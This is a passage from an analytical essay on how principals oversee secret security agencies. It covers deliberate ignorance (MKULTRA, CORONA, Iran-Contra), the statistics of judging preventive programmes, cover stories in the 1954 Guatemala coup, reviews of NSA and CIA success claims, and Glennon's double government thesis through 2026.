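Gottlieb never explained why he kept details from his superiors, and he and Helms had the main research files destroyed in 1973. Most of the surviving papers are financial records or concern earlier projects, and the National Security Archive (2026) reports that many still contain redactions. The lack of any record of a briefing is therefore weak evidence that none took place. There is better evidence that superiors benefited from not knowing. In a later lawsuit, the case against Gottlieb could proceed but the case against Helms could not, because nobody alleged that Helms took a direct part in the drugging.

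### CORONA

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, began as an Air Force project in the 1950s. Foreigners were not supposed to know its details, but it was fairly open inside the government. The team reported to Congress. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, ruled that nobody could build even a mock-up without his approval. Quarles refused to start serious development because nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, the administration was cutting defence spending, and President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space.

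Colonel Frederic Oder and his colleagues then devised a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had cancelled the project in favour of a scientific satellite, and the CIA would secretly revive it. The CIA was convenient because its director could spend money without vouchers. American officials began to take the technology more seriously after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower apparently approved CORONA in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope, and said that "only a handful of people" should know anything about it. CORONA's cameras took some 800,000 pictures between 1960 and 1972, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*.

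This is good evidence that an open chain of command can turn down a valuable idea, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model. Oder's team found another sponsor and the President gave permission; they did not build a satellite without Quarles's knowledge and then show him that it worked. Sputnik also came between the refusal and the approval, so the Air Force might have changed its mind anyway. Joseph and Poznansky treat the months after Sputnik as effectively a separate case.

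The two programmes show why it is hard to forbid only the harmful cases of chosen ignorance. A manager who does not look cannot tell whether he is protecting a satellite or a drug experiment. Joseph and Poznansky expect secret research to produce many failures and a few great successes, but two hand-picked cases cannot show how many of each there were, or whether the successes were worth the harm.

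### Ignorance and deniability

A President can have plausible deniability even if he ordered an operation and knows all about it. A manager in the model has nothing to deny, because he really doesn't know. Investigators may find a memorandum or a witness if a superior gave an order, but they may find nothing if he never asked.

The Iran-Contra affair combined the two. In the mid-1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had barred the government from arming. Reagan had approved arms sales but said he had not known about the money for the Contras. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, testified in 1987 that he had kept this from Reagan to give him deniability, and that he believed Reagan would have approved. As in the model, the subordinate hid something from a superior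 whose aims he thought he shared. Joseph and Poznansky observe that Reagan avoided some of the worst consequences by saying that his staff had acted without his knowledge. But Poindexter testified that the decision to keep Reagan uninformed was his own, so his account doesn't show whether Reagan preferred not to know.

When people can talk without leaving a record, a superior can also know about a project and deny it, instead of staying ignorant. Joseph and Poznansky consider a researcher who briefs her manager informally. This exposes him to more blame than knowing nothing, but less than signing an order. In the worked example, he would accept the briefing if it left him with less than nine-tenths of the pilot's cost, and she would gladly share the blame. Joseph and Poznansky find that complete silence persists when the costs are high.

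### What more access would change

The manager in the model already has perfect access and declines to use it, so giving overseers more access would not solve the problem of secrecy there. If ignorance were worse for him, his staff would behave differently. If x rises from 0.25 to 0.8 in the example, the researcher expects to lose 0.04 from a secret pilot and drops the idea. A law that made managers answerable for what they should have known would have this effect.

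Joseph and Poznansky add a legislature that sets x in advance, and show that it may deliberately keep x low. It too may want the inventions, and it may value the protection compartments give against spies. Legislators may also have little interest in looking, for reasons of their own.

These conclusions hold only if the manager has a stake in the project's success. The inspector general's office had no stake in MKULTRA, and once its staff learned of the tests on unwitting subjects, its report led the agency to stop them. The office's failure in 1957 shows that even overseers who are willing to look need access.

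The model also gives a manager who discovers a secret pilot only two choices, to stop it or to take full responsibility for it as it stands. A real manager could insist on consent and medical supervision, which might make looking worthwhile. He would also look if he feared something bad enough, but in the example the cost to him of a pilot would have to exceed 14.4, more than three times its assumed value, before his quarter share outweighed the expected benefit. The calculation counts the suffering of the people in White's safe houses only if it troubles the two officials or threatens them with a scandal.

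## Why the results of a secret agency are hard to judge

An overseer who does want to look still has to work out whether a secret programme achieved anything. In the earlier example, an agency sells faulty missile parts to a hostile state. The action is hidden because the overseer does not know what the agency sold or to whom. The outcome may be hidden too if the missile explodes at a remote site that only the agency's satellites can see. Even someone who knows about both the sale and the explosion does not know the counterfactual, which is whether the missile would have exploded without the programme.

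The first two obstacles arise because the agency knows more than its overseer. A car owner who doubts a mechanic can test-drive the repaired car or ask another mechanic, but the overseer of a secret agency usually has no other agency to ask. An inspector with a security clearance and access to all the files could remove much of this disadvantage.

Even a secret agency does not know what would have happened without its operation. If it sells a state faulty missile parts and a missile then fails, no file records how that missile would have flown with sound parts. The agency does hold the best evidence for an estimate, such as how often the state's missiles failed before the sale, but it also chooses which of its successes to mention.

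### What fifty quiet years are worth

The counterfactual is especially troublesome when an agency's job is to prevent something that hardly ever happens. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year under a useless protector and a 0.5 percent chance under an effective one, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of fifty quiet years in a row is then:

- Useless protector: 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605
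- Effective protector: 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.778

The second figure divided by the first is about 1.29, so fifty quiet years favour the effective protector only slightly. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be 56 percent confident that the protector is effective.

Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds that the annual risk is 0.5% rather than 1% by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.00505. Reaching 10 to 1 from even odds would take ln 10 / ln 1.00505 = 2.3026 / 0.005038, or roughly 457 quiet years. One catastrophe would halve the odds and cancel about 138 quiet years.

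The same sums give quick answers when disasters are common:

| Yearly chance of disaster (useless / effective protector) | Odds after 50 quiet years | Quiet years needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% | Over 600 million to 1 | 6 |
| 10% / 5% | 15 to 1 | 43 |
| 1% / 0.5% | 1.29 to 1 | 457 |
| 1% / 0% | 1.65 to 1 | 229 |

Even a perfect protector, in the last row, would need more than two centuries to prove itself this way.

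In practice, the overseer's task is harder because she doesn't know the 1 percent figure. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is actually only 0.5 percent without protection, a useless protector will have the same prospects as an effective one in a more dangerous world. She can't distinguish these two cases by counting quiet years, no matter how many there are. She needs other evidence, and she usually gets the agency's own list of successes.

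### How a public failure can hide a secret success

Some actions by secret agencies have visible results, such as the fall of a foreign government. The public then knows the outcome but has to guess what the agency did. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) models how an audience makes this guess and how a government can mislead it.

In one model, a leader who wants some result abroad can take a public action, such as imposing sanctions, a covert action, both or neither. A covert action comes to light with probability λ. Before she chooses, her advisers tell her whether the public action is likely to work. Her audience, which may be voters, a legislature or foreign governments, never learns what they told her. It sees any public action, the result and any covert action that has come to light, and then rewards or punishes her. It wants to reward only scrupulous leaders, who would never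 act covertly, and at the start it thinks she is probably one of them.

The leader's payoff is y + βr − kₚaₚ − k꜀a꜀. Here y is 1 if the policy succeeds, r is 1 if the audience rewards her, and β is how much she values that reward. Similarly, aₚ is 1 if she takes the public action, a꜀ is 1 if she takes the covert action, and kₚ and k꜀ are the amounts by which these actions reduce her payoff.

If an official's covert action comes to light, the audience punishes her. If nothing comes to light, the audience has to infer from a success whether she acted covertly. In an invented example, suppose the audience thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she acted covertly, whatever she did in public. Covert action works 70 percent of the time and has a 20 percent risk of exposure, and luck alone brings success 10 percent of the time. If she did nothing in public, the chance of a hidden covert success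 is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168, and the chance of a lucky success without covert action is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. After a success with no exposure, the audience should be 0.168/0.238, or about 71 percent, sure that she acted covertly, although it has no direct evidence.

Suppose she also imposes sanctions. The audience thinks sanctions would work half the time on their own and 85 percent of the time together with covert action. The two chances become 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.204 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the audience's suspicion falls to 37 percent. The sanctions reduce suspicion even if the leader knows they were useless, as long as the audience thinks they might have worked. If the audience also knew they were useless, it would see them as a cover story and infer that she was acting covertly.

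In the full model, the leader anticipates this reasoning, and her best choice depends on λ. When exposure is very likely, she avoids covert action, so the audience attributes unexplained successes to luck. When exposure is less likely, she sometimes takes the risk, and the audience becomes more suspicious of unexplained successes until it punishes them without direct evidence. If the likelihood falls below a still lower threshold, she sometimes adds a public action that isn't worthwhile in itself, purely as a cover story. This draws attention and makes the audience more suspicious at first, so it helps her only if the policy then succeeds.

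A cover story leaves the public worse off than if it knew nothing, because people may believe that the sanctions worked and ask for more of them. Joseph and Malis also warn that strong watchdogs can mislead the public, because people who trust them to expose most covert action will assume there was none when the watchdogs report nothing.

### Guatemala, 1954

Joseph and Malis apply the model to PBSUCCESS, a CIA operation that President Eisenhower authorised in August 1953 to overthrow Jacobo Arbenz, the elected president of Guatemala. Arbenz had appointed communists to government posts and begun land reform. The CIA planned to train and arm 480 Guatemalans under Castillo Armas, a former coup plotter, and to use propaganda, threats and bribes to convince loyalists that defending Arbenz was futile. Arbenz resigned on 27 June 1954.

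The Eisenhower administration put public pressure on Guatemala even while CIA officers were in the field. In March 1954 it put an anti-communist resolution aimed at the country at the top of a regional conference's agenda. When a ship brought Czechoslovak weapons to Guatemala in May, Eisenhower protested publicly and imposed a naval blockade. Officials had doubts about such open pressure. The American ambassador, John Peurifoy, had advised that economic sanctions would probably backfire, and a CIA paper warned that harsh speeches could be counterproductive.

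CIA records show that officials worried about what people would infer. Frank Wisner, who ran the agency's covert operations, warned that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". His staff later asked for diplomatic approaches to Nicaragua and Honduras to maintain the fiction that the United States had no connection with the operation. When members of Congress asked Peurifoy about covert involvement after the coup in Guatemala, he pointed to the naval patrol and diplomacy. Two years later, a historian who reviewed the published inquiries and interviewed Guatemalan sources found little evidence that American officials had joined the plot, and gave much more weight to what the United States had done openly, particularly at the United Nations.

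This is good evidence that officials feared inference, but weaker evidence that they took public action for that reason. In April 1954 Wisner himself wanted to go ahead without further public measures. Open American hostility may also have helped the coup directly, by persuading Guatemalan officers that Arbenz would lose. Joseph and Malis reply that officials had already judged public measures insufficient on their own, and that those measures seem to have made observers less suspicious. But Joseph and Malis chose the case because it fitted their model, so it can illustrate the mechanism but cannot show how common it is.

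### The 54 plots

When an agency says it has prevented an attack, the public usually sees neither the action nor the result. For the NSA's telephone records programme, reviewers later checked such claims against classified files.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes how the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk from late 2001. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what people said. A secret court approved the programme from 2006, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agency kept the records for five years. An analyst with reasonable grounds to link a number to terrorism could look up the numbers it had been in contact with, then the contacts of those numbers, and then the contacts of those contacts.

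The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Later that month the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped prevent "potential terrorist events over 50 times since 9-11", according to DW's *NSA* (2013). The number covered both the telephone records and a separate programme that intercepted foreigners' communications. The Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says* reports that he divided the 54 cases into 42 plots and 12 cases of support for terrorists. Only 13 of the 54 had a link to the United States.

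The claim became stronger as people repeated it. ProPublica's *How the NSA’s Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* found that Alexander usually said the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" of the 54 cases. But an NSA slideshow with his name on it credited the programmes with foiling 54 plots or attacks, and President Obama, three television networks and at least six members of Congress said similar things. When a Senate committee chairman pressed Alexander on the numbers in October 2013, he conceded that the telephone database had foiled only one plot, or perhaps two (The Washington Times, 2013).

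The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with members from both parties, then examined the 12 cases in which the NSA had used telephone records. It sorted them by the kind of benefit they offered, and some cases fell under more than one heading:

| Possible benefit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
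| Helping to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Finding that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

One of the best-known cases was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier, and the FBI followed the sender, Najibullah Zazi, from Colorado to New York. The telephone records supplied a previously unknown number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about. The one suspect in the table was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number already had links to open investigations.

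The board could not know what would have happened without the programme, so it used the files to answer the narrower question of whether the FBI already had the information or could have obtained the same records with an ordinary, targeted request. In nearly every case the answer was yes, and the board concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value" against terrorism.

Two of its five members disagreed with the majority about the programme's value. Rachel Brand argued that a preventive tool might not prove its worth until the next large plot, when analysts would need old records immediately. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority had undervalued the programme's help in sorting leads and the peace of mind it provided, although she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

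Brand's argument is another case of the rare-event problem. A tool meant to prevent another September 11 could go seven years without a decisive case and still be useful. But someone could defend a useless programme the same way, so the argument needs other evidence. Officials offered the example of Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker who had called a house in Yemen from San Diego while the NSA was listening but could not see his number. The board answered that the CIA already knew he had an American visa and had failed to tell the FBI, and that tracing his calls did not require everyone's records. Quick access to records also did not help to disrupt a plot in any of the four urgent cases. A narrower successor programme did little better. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, notes that it produced 15 reports between 2015 and 2019, that two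 of them gave the FBI unique information, and that one led to an investigation.

### Twenty claimed successes

The CIA's interrogation programme led to a longer dispute. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) counts 119 known detainees in CIA custody after September 11, 2001. The agency subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding and sleep deprivation for up to 180 hours. It told the White House, Congress and the Justice Department that the techniques had thwarted specific plots and were necessary to get "otherwise unavailable" intelligence.

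The committee's staff went through more than six million pages of CIA material and checked 20 of the most prominent examples. In some, they found no connection between the success and anything a detainee had said during or after the techniques. In the others, the government already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the techniques began.

In its reply, the CIA (2013) insisted that the programme had produced unique intelligence that helped to disrupt plots, capture terrorists and save lives. It objected that the staff had relied on documents and, because a criminal investigation was under way, had interviewed nobody. Republicans on the committee also complained about the lack of interviews, according to The Washington Times (2014). The committee did have transcripts of the CIA inspector general's interviews with many of the officials.

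The following year, the CIA's *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014) corrected parts of the agency's reply. The agency had said that some fragmentary information about a second shoe bomber was unavailable to it, but FBI information about him appeared in a CIA briefing item from January 2002. In explaining how it found the Indonesian militant Hambali, the agency had also said that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, gave his information before another detainee, Majid Khan, when he actually gave it afterward. The CIA maintained that it had needed information from both men. The corrections bring the agency's account closer to the committee's on two questions of fact, but they do not settle all 20 cases.

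The CIA also admitted that it had never made a comprehensive and independent analysis of whether the techniques worked, and that it had let contractors who helped design them judge their effectiveness. It took no position on whether it could have obtained the same intelligence by other means, calling the answer forever "unknowable". The agency's director, John Brennan, who considered the techniques inappropriate, said at a news conference reported in Roll Call's *CIA Director* (2014) that nobody could know whether the techniques had caused detainees to give useful information.

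If that is right, the CIA also could not have known it earlier, when it told others that the techniques were necessary. The same difficulty limits the committee's broader finding that the techniques were ineffective. Interrogators usually began using them as soon as a detainee arrived, so in most cases there is no record of what the person would have said under ordinary questioning. Seven of the 39 detainees produced no intelligence, and other detainees gave accurate information without the techniques. But the CIA did not choose at random whom to use them on, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether the techniques worked. It is much easier to use the files to disprove a particular claim of success than to measure what the techniques achieved overall.

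### What principals can judge instead

A principal can set procedures and check that the agency follows them, but the agency can follow them carefully and still achieve very little. Under the telephone records programme, one of 22 designated officials had to approve each number before an analyst searched for it, and the court renewed its order about every 90 days. The NSA reported its own breaches to the court, which Brand took as a sign that oversight was working. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no evidence of bad faith in the programme, but it also found little benefit.

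Procedures for evaluation may be more useful. Brand wanted officials to reassess the programme at regular intervals and brief the relevant congressional committees, and Cook wanted the agencies to develop ways to measure a programme's value against that of other tools. Anyone could have objected to the CIA's arrangement with its contractors without knowing what the interrogations had achieved. Regular evaluation still depends on asking the right question, since a review that counted reports sent to the FBI would have made the telephone programme look productive.

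Reviewers can look at results directly by sampling cases. The reviews of the 12 and the 20 cases both started with examples the agencies had chosen or promoted. Such examples are a fair test of an agency's claims, because if its best cases fail, the rest are unlikely to be better. But finding out what the agency normally does takes a random sample, and probably a large one. If reviewers open 30 files at random and find no serious abuse, the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent, since at that rate they would draw 30 clean files about 4 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent with similar confidence would take about 300 clean files. Reviewers would also need a complete list of files to draw from, and an official who wants to hide a programme can leave it off the list.

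Near misses, incidents that could easily have become disasters, happen more often than disasters, so they provide evidence faster. Suppose a serious near miss occurs in 20 percent of years under a useless protector and in 10 percent under an effective one. If five of fifty years have a near miss, the odds favour the effective protector by about 6 to 1, compared with 1.29 to 1 from the absence of catastrophe alone. This assumes that whatever prevents near misses also prevents catastrophes, which may be false if an agency is good at stopping amateurs but not experts.

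Near misses are also easy to miscount. A rise in the count may mean that the danger has grown or that the agency has become better at noticing it. An agency that fears blame has a reason to leave incidents out, while one that wants a larger budget may count a suspicious telephone call as a foiled attack. Principals can limit such miscounting by defining a near miss in advance and having someone outside the agency do the count, but that person will need access to the agency's secrets.

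## Whether security policy escapes elected control: the double government thesis

Overseers who cannot judge a secret agency's results have to rely heavily on its advice. In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), the law professor Michael Glennon argues that this dependence has gone so far in the United States that elected officials no longer make security policy. He claims that a few hundred senior officials make it, while Congress, the courts and even the President mostly lend it their authority.

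Glennon had watched the process as a lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to Tufts Now's *shadow government* (2014), he sent an early version to friends, mostly veterans of the CIA, the State Department and the military, and asked whether he was wrong. All of them said he was right. Their agreement is some evidence, since few outsiders could check such a claim, but they were his friends, and people inside a bureaucracy may overrate its power.

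### Bagehot's two sets of institutions

The idea comes from *The English Constitution* (1867), in which the British journalist Walter Bagehot divided his country's institutions into "dignified" and "efficient" ones. The monarchy and the House of Lords were dignified, and won the public's loyalty through their age and ceremony. The country was governed by the efficient institutions, which were the House of Commons, the cabinet and the prime minister. People obeyed the ministers because they revered the queen, so the ministers had good reason to keep her and to leave her a little real power. Bagehot called this arrangement "double government".

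Glennon suspects that few Britons really believed Queen Victoria governed, but he keeps Bagehot's central claim that two sets of institutions can grow up side by side, one supplying legitimacy and the other expertise. He calls America's dignified institutions (the President, Congress and the courts) "Madisonian", after James Madison, a principal designer of the Constitution, who expected each to defend its powers against the others. The efficient institution is the "Trumanite network", the several hundred people at the top of the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies. It is named after President Truman, who set up much of the modern security apparatus.

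Glennon thinks American power has moved from elected institutions to unelected officials, while elections and inaugurations continue as before. In Britain, power had moved the other way, from a monarch to an elected house, while the monarchy kept its ceremonies. He does not allege a conspiracy. This network of officials grew up in public view, and anyone can find out who runs the CIA, but he thinks most people don't realize how much such officials decide.

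### Why officials keep old policies

In 2004 the Defense Department and related agencies had 668,000 civilian employees, of whom 247 were political appointees. A new President therefore has to rely on career officials, and on people who move in and out of government, to direct the agencies. Glennon argues that both groups' incentives favour continuing what the agencies already do.

Officials' main incentive to keep security programmes is to avoid blame for an attack. If a programme costs taxpayers $100 million a year and prevents expected damage of only $20 million, the public would gain by ending it. But the official in charge does not pay the $100 million, and if she closes the programme and an attack follows, she may have to explain herself to a commission of inquiry. She does better by keeping it and stressing the danger, so security programmes are easier to expand than to shrink.

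Proposing a change can also hurt an official's career, because the official has to answer for a new policy that fails but can blame a predecessor for an inherited one. Glennon repeats the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a meeting at which President Obama asked eighteen advisers whether anyone thought the United States should leave Afghanistan, and none of them spoke.

### What secrecy adds

Officials in any ministry may be cautious and protective of their budgets, but Glennon believes that secrecy does the most to hold the security network together. Its members can discuss their work with almost no one outside it, so they hear few objections. Outside experts usually lack clearances, and insiders have signed agreements to submit their writing for review before publication. A legislator who doubts a warning about a classified threat has to ask the officials who issued it.

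Secrecy also hides who made a decision. In July 2013 the Obama administration chose not to determine whether Egypt's army had carried out a coup. A finding that it had would have required the administration to cut off military aid. When a reporter repeatedly asked the State Department's spokeswoman who had made this choice, she would say only that the national security team had agreed to it. An answer like hers protects everyone in the group, not just a particular superior as plausible deniability does, so a legislator who wants someone to justify the decision does not know whom to call.

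The argument doesn't depend on deep secrets. People may know that the NSA intercepts messages and still not know who chose the targets or whether anyone objected to them.

### From Bush to Obama

Glennon's main evidence is that Obama criticised George W. Bush's security policies as a senator and then kept most of them as President. The table gives some of his examples.

| Policy | What happened under Obama |
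|---|---|
| Sending terrorism suspects abroad for detention and interrogation | Continued |
| The military prison at Guantánamo Bay | Stayed open |
| Covert drone strikes in Pakistan | Rose to 283 by September 2012, about six times Bush's total |
| Covert action programmes | All continued |
| Cyberattacks on Iran | Continued |
| Bulk collection of telephone records | Continued |
| Espionage Act cases against leakers | Eight in his first term, after three in the previous 92 years |
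| The CIA's harsh interrogations | Ended |

Glennon also names sixteen senior officials who served both presidents, including Robert Gates, who remained Secretary of Defense. John Rizzo, formerly the CIA's top lawyer, said the new administration changed virtually nothing in the agency's programmes apart from interrogation.

This is good evidence of continuity across one change of President, but not of who caused it. Obama may have kept the drone strikes because he wanted them. Cases in which a President asked for something else and did not get it are more useful. During the review of the Afghan war, Obama complained that the military had given him four options, two of them unrealistic and the other two almost identical. A member of his staff suggested that Gates and three top commanders might resign if he approved fewer troops than they wanted. Obama sent reinforcements, though fewer than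 the commander in Afghanistan had requested, and set a date to begin bringing them home. The officials had clearly narrowed his choices, but this was an open war, debated daily in the newspapers, so secrecy can explain only part of their influence.

### Courts, Congress and the President

Glennon thinks the courts are weak partly because presidents appoint judges who have worked for the executive branch. As a Justice Department lawyer, William Rehnquist helped shape the rules for military intelligence on civil disturbances. After joining the Supreme Court, he voted with the 5–4 majority that dismissed a challenge to army surveillance of civilians. Judges also dismiss many security cases before hearing the main argument. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights advocates could not challenge a surveillance law, because they could not show that it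 had harmed them, which was hard to do when the surveillance was secret.

The Supreme Court ruled against the government over military trials in 2006 and over Guantánamo prisoners' right to challenge their detention in 2008. Glennon replies that, as of 2010, fewer than 4 percent of releases from Guantánamo had followed a court order. That figure may understate the courts' influence, since a government that expects to lose a case can release the prisoner first.

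Members of Congress deal with every subject from medical taxes to Syria, and none wants to have voted against a security measure just before an attack. Officials draft many of the bills, lobby for them and supply arguments during debates. Glennon considers the intelligence oversight committees dysfunctional. When the House debated the telephone records programme in July 2013, the chairman of its intelligence committee spoke of "we the intelligence community".

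The House voted that day, by 217 to 205, to let the programme continue. Glennon treats the vote as a victory for the network, but seven members could have reversed it by changing sides, and Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one in 2015. Both votes followed Snowden's leak, which suggests members had more power than Glennon allows but until then had lacked the information or public pressure to use it.

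In the boldest part of the thesis, Glennon thinks officials would obey a President's order to reverse security policy, but that no President would give one. Such an order could bring resignations, accusations of weakness and blame for the next attack. When Bill Clinton tried to end the ban on gay people in the military, an uproar in the armed forces and Congress forced him to compromise. Glennon concludes that no President is strong enough for a "frontal assault" on the network and that presidents can only challenge its policies one at a time. BU Law's *In Matters of National Security, the President No Longer Decides, He Presides* reports a 2015 lecture in which he repeated the argument.

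### Other explanations for continuity

Bush and Obama may simply have reached similar conclusions after facing similar threats and reading the same intelligence. Glennon discusses this possibility, which he calls the "rational actor model", in the book he developed from the article. The Cato Institute's review of the book, *National Security and Double Government*, explains the model as the idea that the country has these policies because it needs them.

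One possible reply in Glennon's article is that the officials who benefit from a large threat also provide the only full assessment of it, so a President who responds sensibly to that assessment may still be following their lead. This makes the two explanations hard to separate, but it does not show that the officials exaggerated. Glennon admits that it is unclear how far they inflated the threats behind Obama's policies, because the information is classified.

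Another explanation is the "imperial presidency", the view that presidents have taken power from Congress and like to keep it. Glennon answers that officials usually write the orders that a President signs. This is weak evidence of who is in control, because the officials may have drafted exactly what the President wanted.

Elected politicians also depend on experts in trade, finance and climate policy. Glennon accepts this, but says that security officials are different because they can kill, jail and spy on people and hide what they have done. That is a good reason to worry more about security officials than about trade economists, but it does not show that they have more influence over their elected superiors.

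The book covers further theories about bureaucracies and networks. According to the contents list in Better Read's *national security and double government*, a bookseller's page, the chapter on them closes with a section called "The Myth of Alternative Competing Hypotheses". Several causes may well operate together, but they lead to different expectations in some situations:

| Situation | If similar threats explain continuity | If presidents want the powers | If double government is right |
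|---|---|---|---|
| The threat shrinks and the officials stay | Policy shrinks too | The President's wishes decide | Policy continues |
| The President replaces the officials and the threat stays the same | Policy continues | The President's wishes decide | Policy continues, because newcomers face the same incentives |
| The President orders a reversal that officials oppose | The order probably fails or does not last if the threat is real | Policy changes | The President backs down or gets little of what he wanted |

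The FBI's long investigation of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People shows that a programme can outlast its justification. But presidents also wanted political intelligence from the FBI, so this is not a clear case of officials defeating a President.

The most informative case would be a president who knew about a secret programme, tried to end it and failed. Researchers would need a private record of what he wanted before and after his briefings. If new intelligence changed his mind, the security threat would explain the outcome. If he still wanted to end the programme but gave in to threats of resignation, that would be strong evidence for Glennon's thesis. Comparing secret programmes with open policies would also help, because if secrecy protects the network, presidents should find the secret programmes harder to change.

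### Objections to the thesis

Obama's later foreign policy is a problem for Glennon. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* points out that the White House actually led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba, not just in appearance. Glennon's network includes diplomats, so he cannot treat these cases as outside his theory. Obama's own aides negotiated the opening to Cuba in secret. Secrecy can therefore help either the President or the permanent officials bypass the other.

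The end of the CIA's harsh interrogations also counts against a strong version of the thesis, since the agency had defended them as necessary. Glennon lists it as an exception and argues that double government needs some, because a public that never saw a President prevail over the network would stop believing that elections mattered. This may be true, but it protects the theory from almost any counterexample, because he can count a policy that continues as evidence of the network's power and a policy that ends as a way of hiding it. The thesis is testable only if the exceptions have to be minor, and ending the interrogation programme is hard to call minor.

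Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, thinks presidents became more constrained after September 11, 2001. Glennon quotes his argument that press revelations informed the public and prompted activists, courts and Congress to change the government's course. Goldsmith calls this "self-correction". On his account, Obama could keep many of Bush's policies because other institutions had already revised or approved them.

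Events before 2009 partly support each of them. The CIA had last waterboarded a prisoner in 2003, and the Supreme Court had forced changes to military trials, as Goldsmith would expect. But surveillance changed less. In March 2004, after the Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that part of the NSA's collection of internet data was illegal, the Attorney General refused to reauthorise it and Bush withdrew his approval. Within four months, Justice Department and NSA lawyers had obtained a secret court order that put the collection on a new legal basis and gave the agency essentially the same authority as before.

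In *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, the political scientist Clifford Bob praises Glennon's account of Congress but finds it hard to tell who belongs to which of the two governments. Truman, an elected president, created much of the security network, and Eisenhower, a general before he was elected president, warned against the power of the military and its suppliers. Members of Bush's administration pressed CIA analysts for intelligence that would support war with Iraq, so political leaders influenced the agency as well as being influenced by it. Bob suggests that a widely shared belief in America's special role might explain some of the policies.

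The difficulty of sorting people matters because the theory depends on dividing them into two sides. Gates had spent much of his career at the CIA, but two presidents chose him as Secretary of Defense, and either could have chosen someone else. If he counts as a Trumanite whenever he persuades a President, the theory will always lead to the conclusion that the network is in charge.

### When a President fights the officials

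Glennon expected presidents and security officials to avoid open conflict because it damages both, but Donald Trump sought it. In May 2017 he dismissed the FBI's director, James Comey, who testified to the Senate's intelligence committee the next month. The Law Gazette's *National Security and Double Government* suggests that Glennon's readers might have interpreted that testimony differently from other people.

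Trump's first term, from 2017 to 2021, offers mixed evidence on the thesis. In 2018 he left the nuclear agreement with Iran, which his Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, had publicly supported keeping. Later that year he ordered all American troops out of Syria. Mattis resigned, and some troops were still there when Trump left office. Trump also complained that the intelligence agencies had spied on his campaign, but in January 2018 he signed a renewal of one of the NSA's main surveillance laws. Leaving a public agreement while keeping a largely secret surveillance power fits the idea that secret powers last longer, though he may have kept this one because he found it useful.

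In his second term, Trump replaced more of the senior officials. In 2025 he dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Charles Q. Brown, and the NSA's director, Timothy Haugh. In May 2026 Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would step down as Director of National Intelligence, the official who coordinates the intelligence agencies. Trump gave the post temporarily to William Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (Edwards, 2026, *William Pulte Named Acting Director of National Intelligence*). In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026), Brian O'Neill, a former CIA official, took the appointment as a sign that the office might be serving a more political function instead of competing to advise the President.

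*Trump Picks New Intelligence Chief After Revolt Over Pulte* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Pulte's appointment derailed the renewal of one of the government's most powerful surveillance laws. On 11 June, Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan and a former head of the agency that regulates financial markets. The same day, the House rejected a three-week extension of the law, which was due to expire the following night. Pulte kept working in the meantime. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 25 June, reports that he had removed about fifty career and political staff since the previous Friday.

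### Who inherits the secrets

The dismissals contradict Glennon's claim that no President could risk a frontal assault. He assumed that a President who made one would lose public support. When he wrote, 76 percent of Americans told pollsters they had confidence in the military and 36 percent in the presidency. But a President whose supporters distrust the intelligence agencies may gain from attacking them. Glennon saw that distrust of government was growing, but he expected it to make the whole government less effective. He also wrote that the sudden rise of a strongman was "not a real risk", and he gave little attention to what a President might do with the network's powers after taking control of it.

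A defender of the thesis could answer that the newcomers will face the same incentives as the people they replaced and will continue the same programmes. An outsider might depend more on the remaining staff than an experienced director would. It is too early to judge this from the events of June 2026, and the most relevant evidence, on whether covert operations changed after the officials lost their jobs, is secret.

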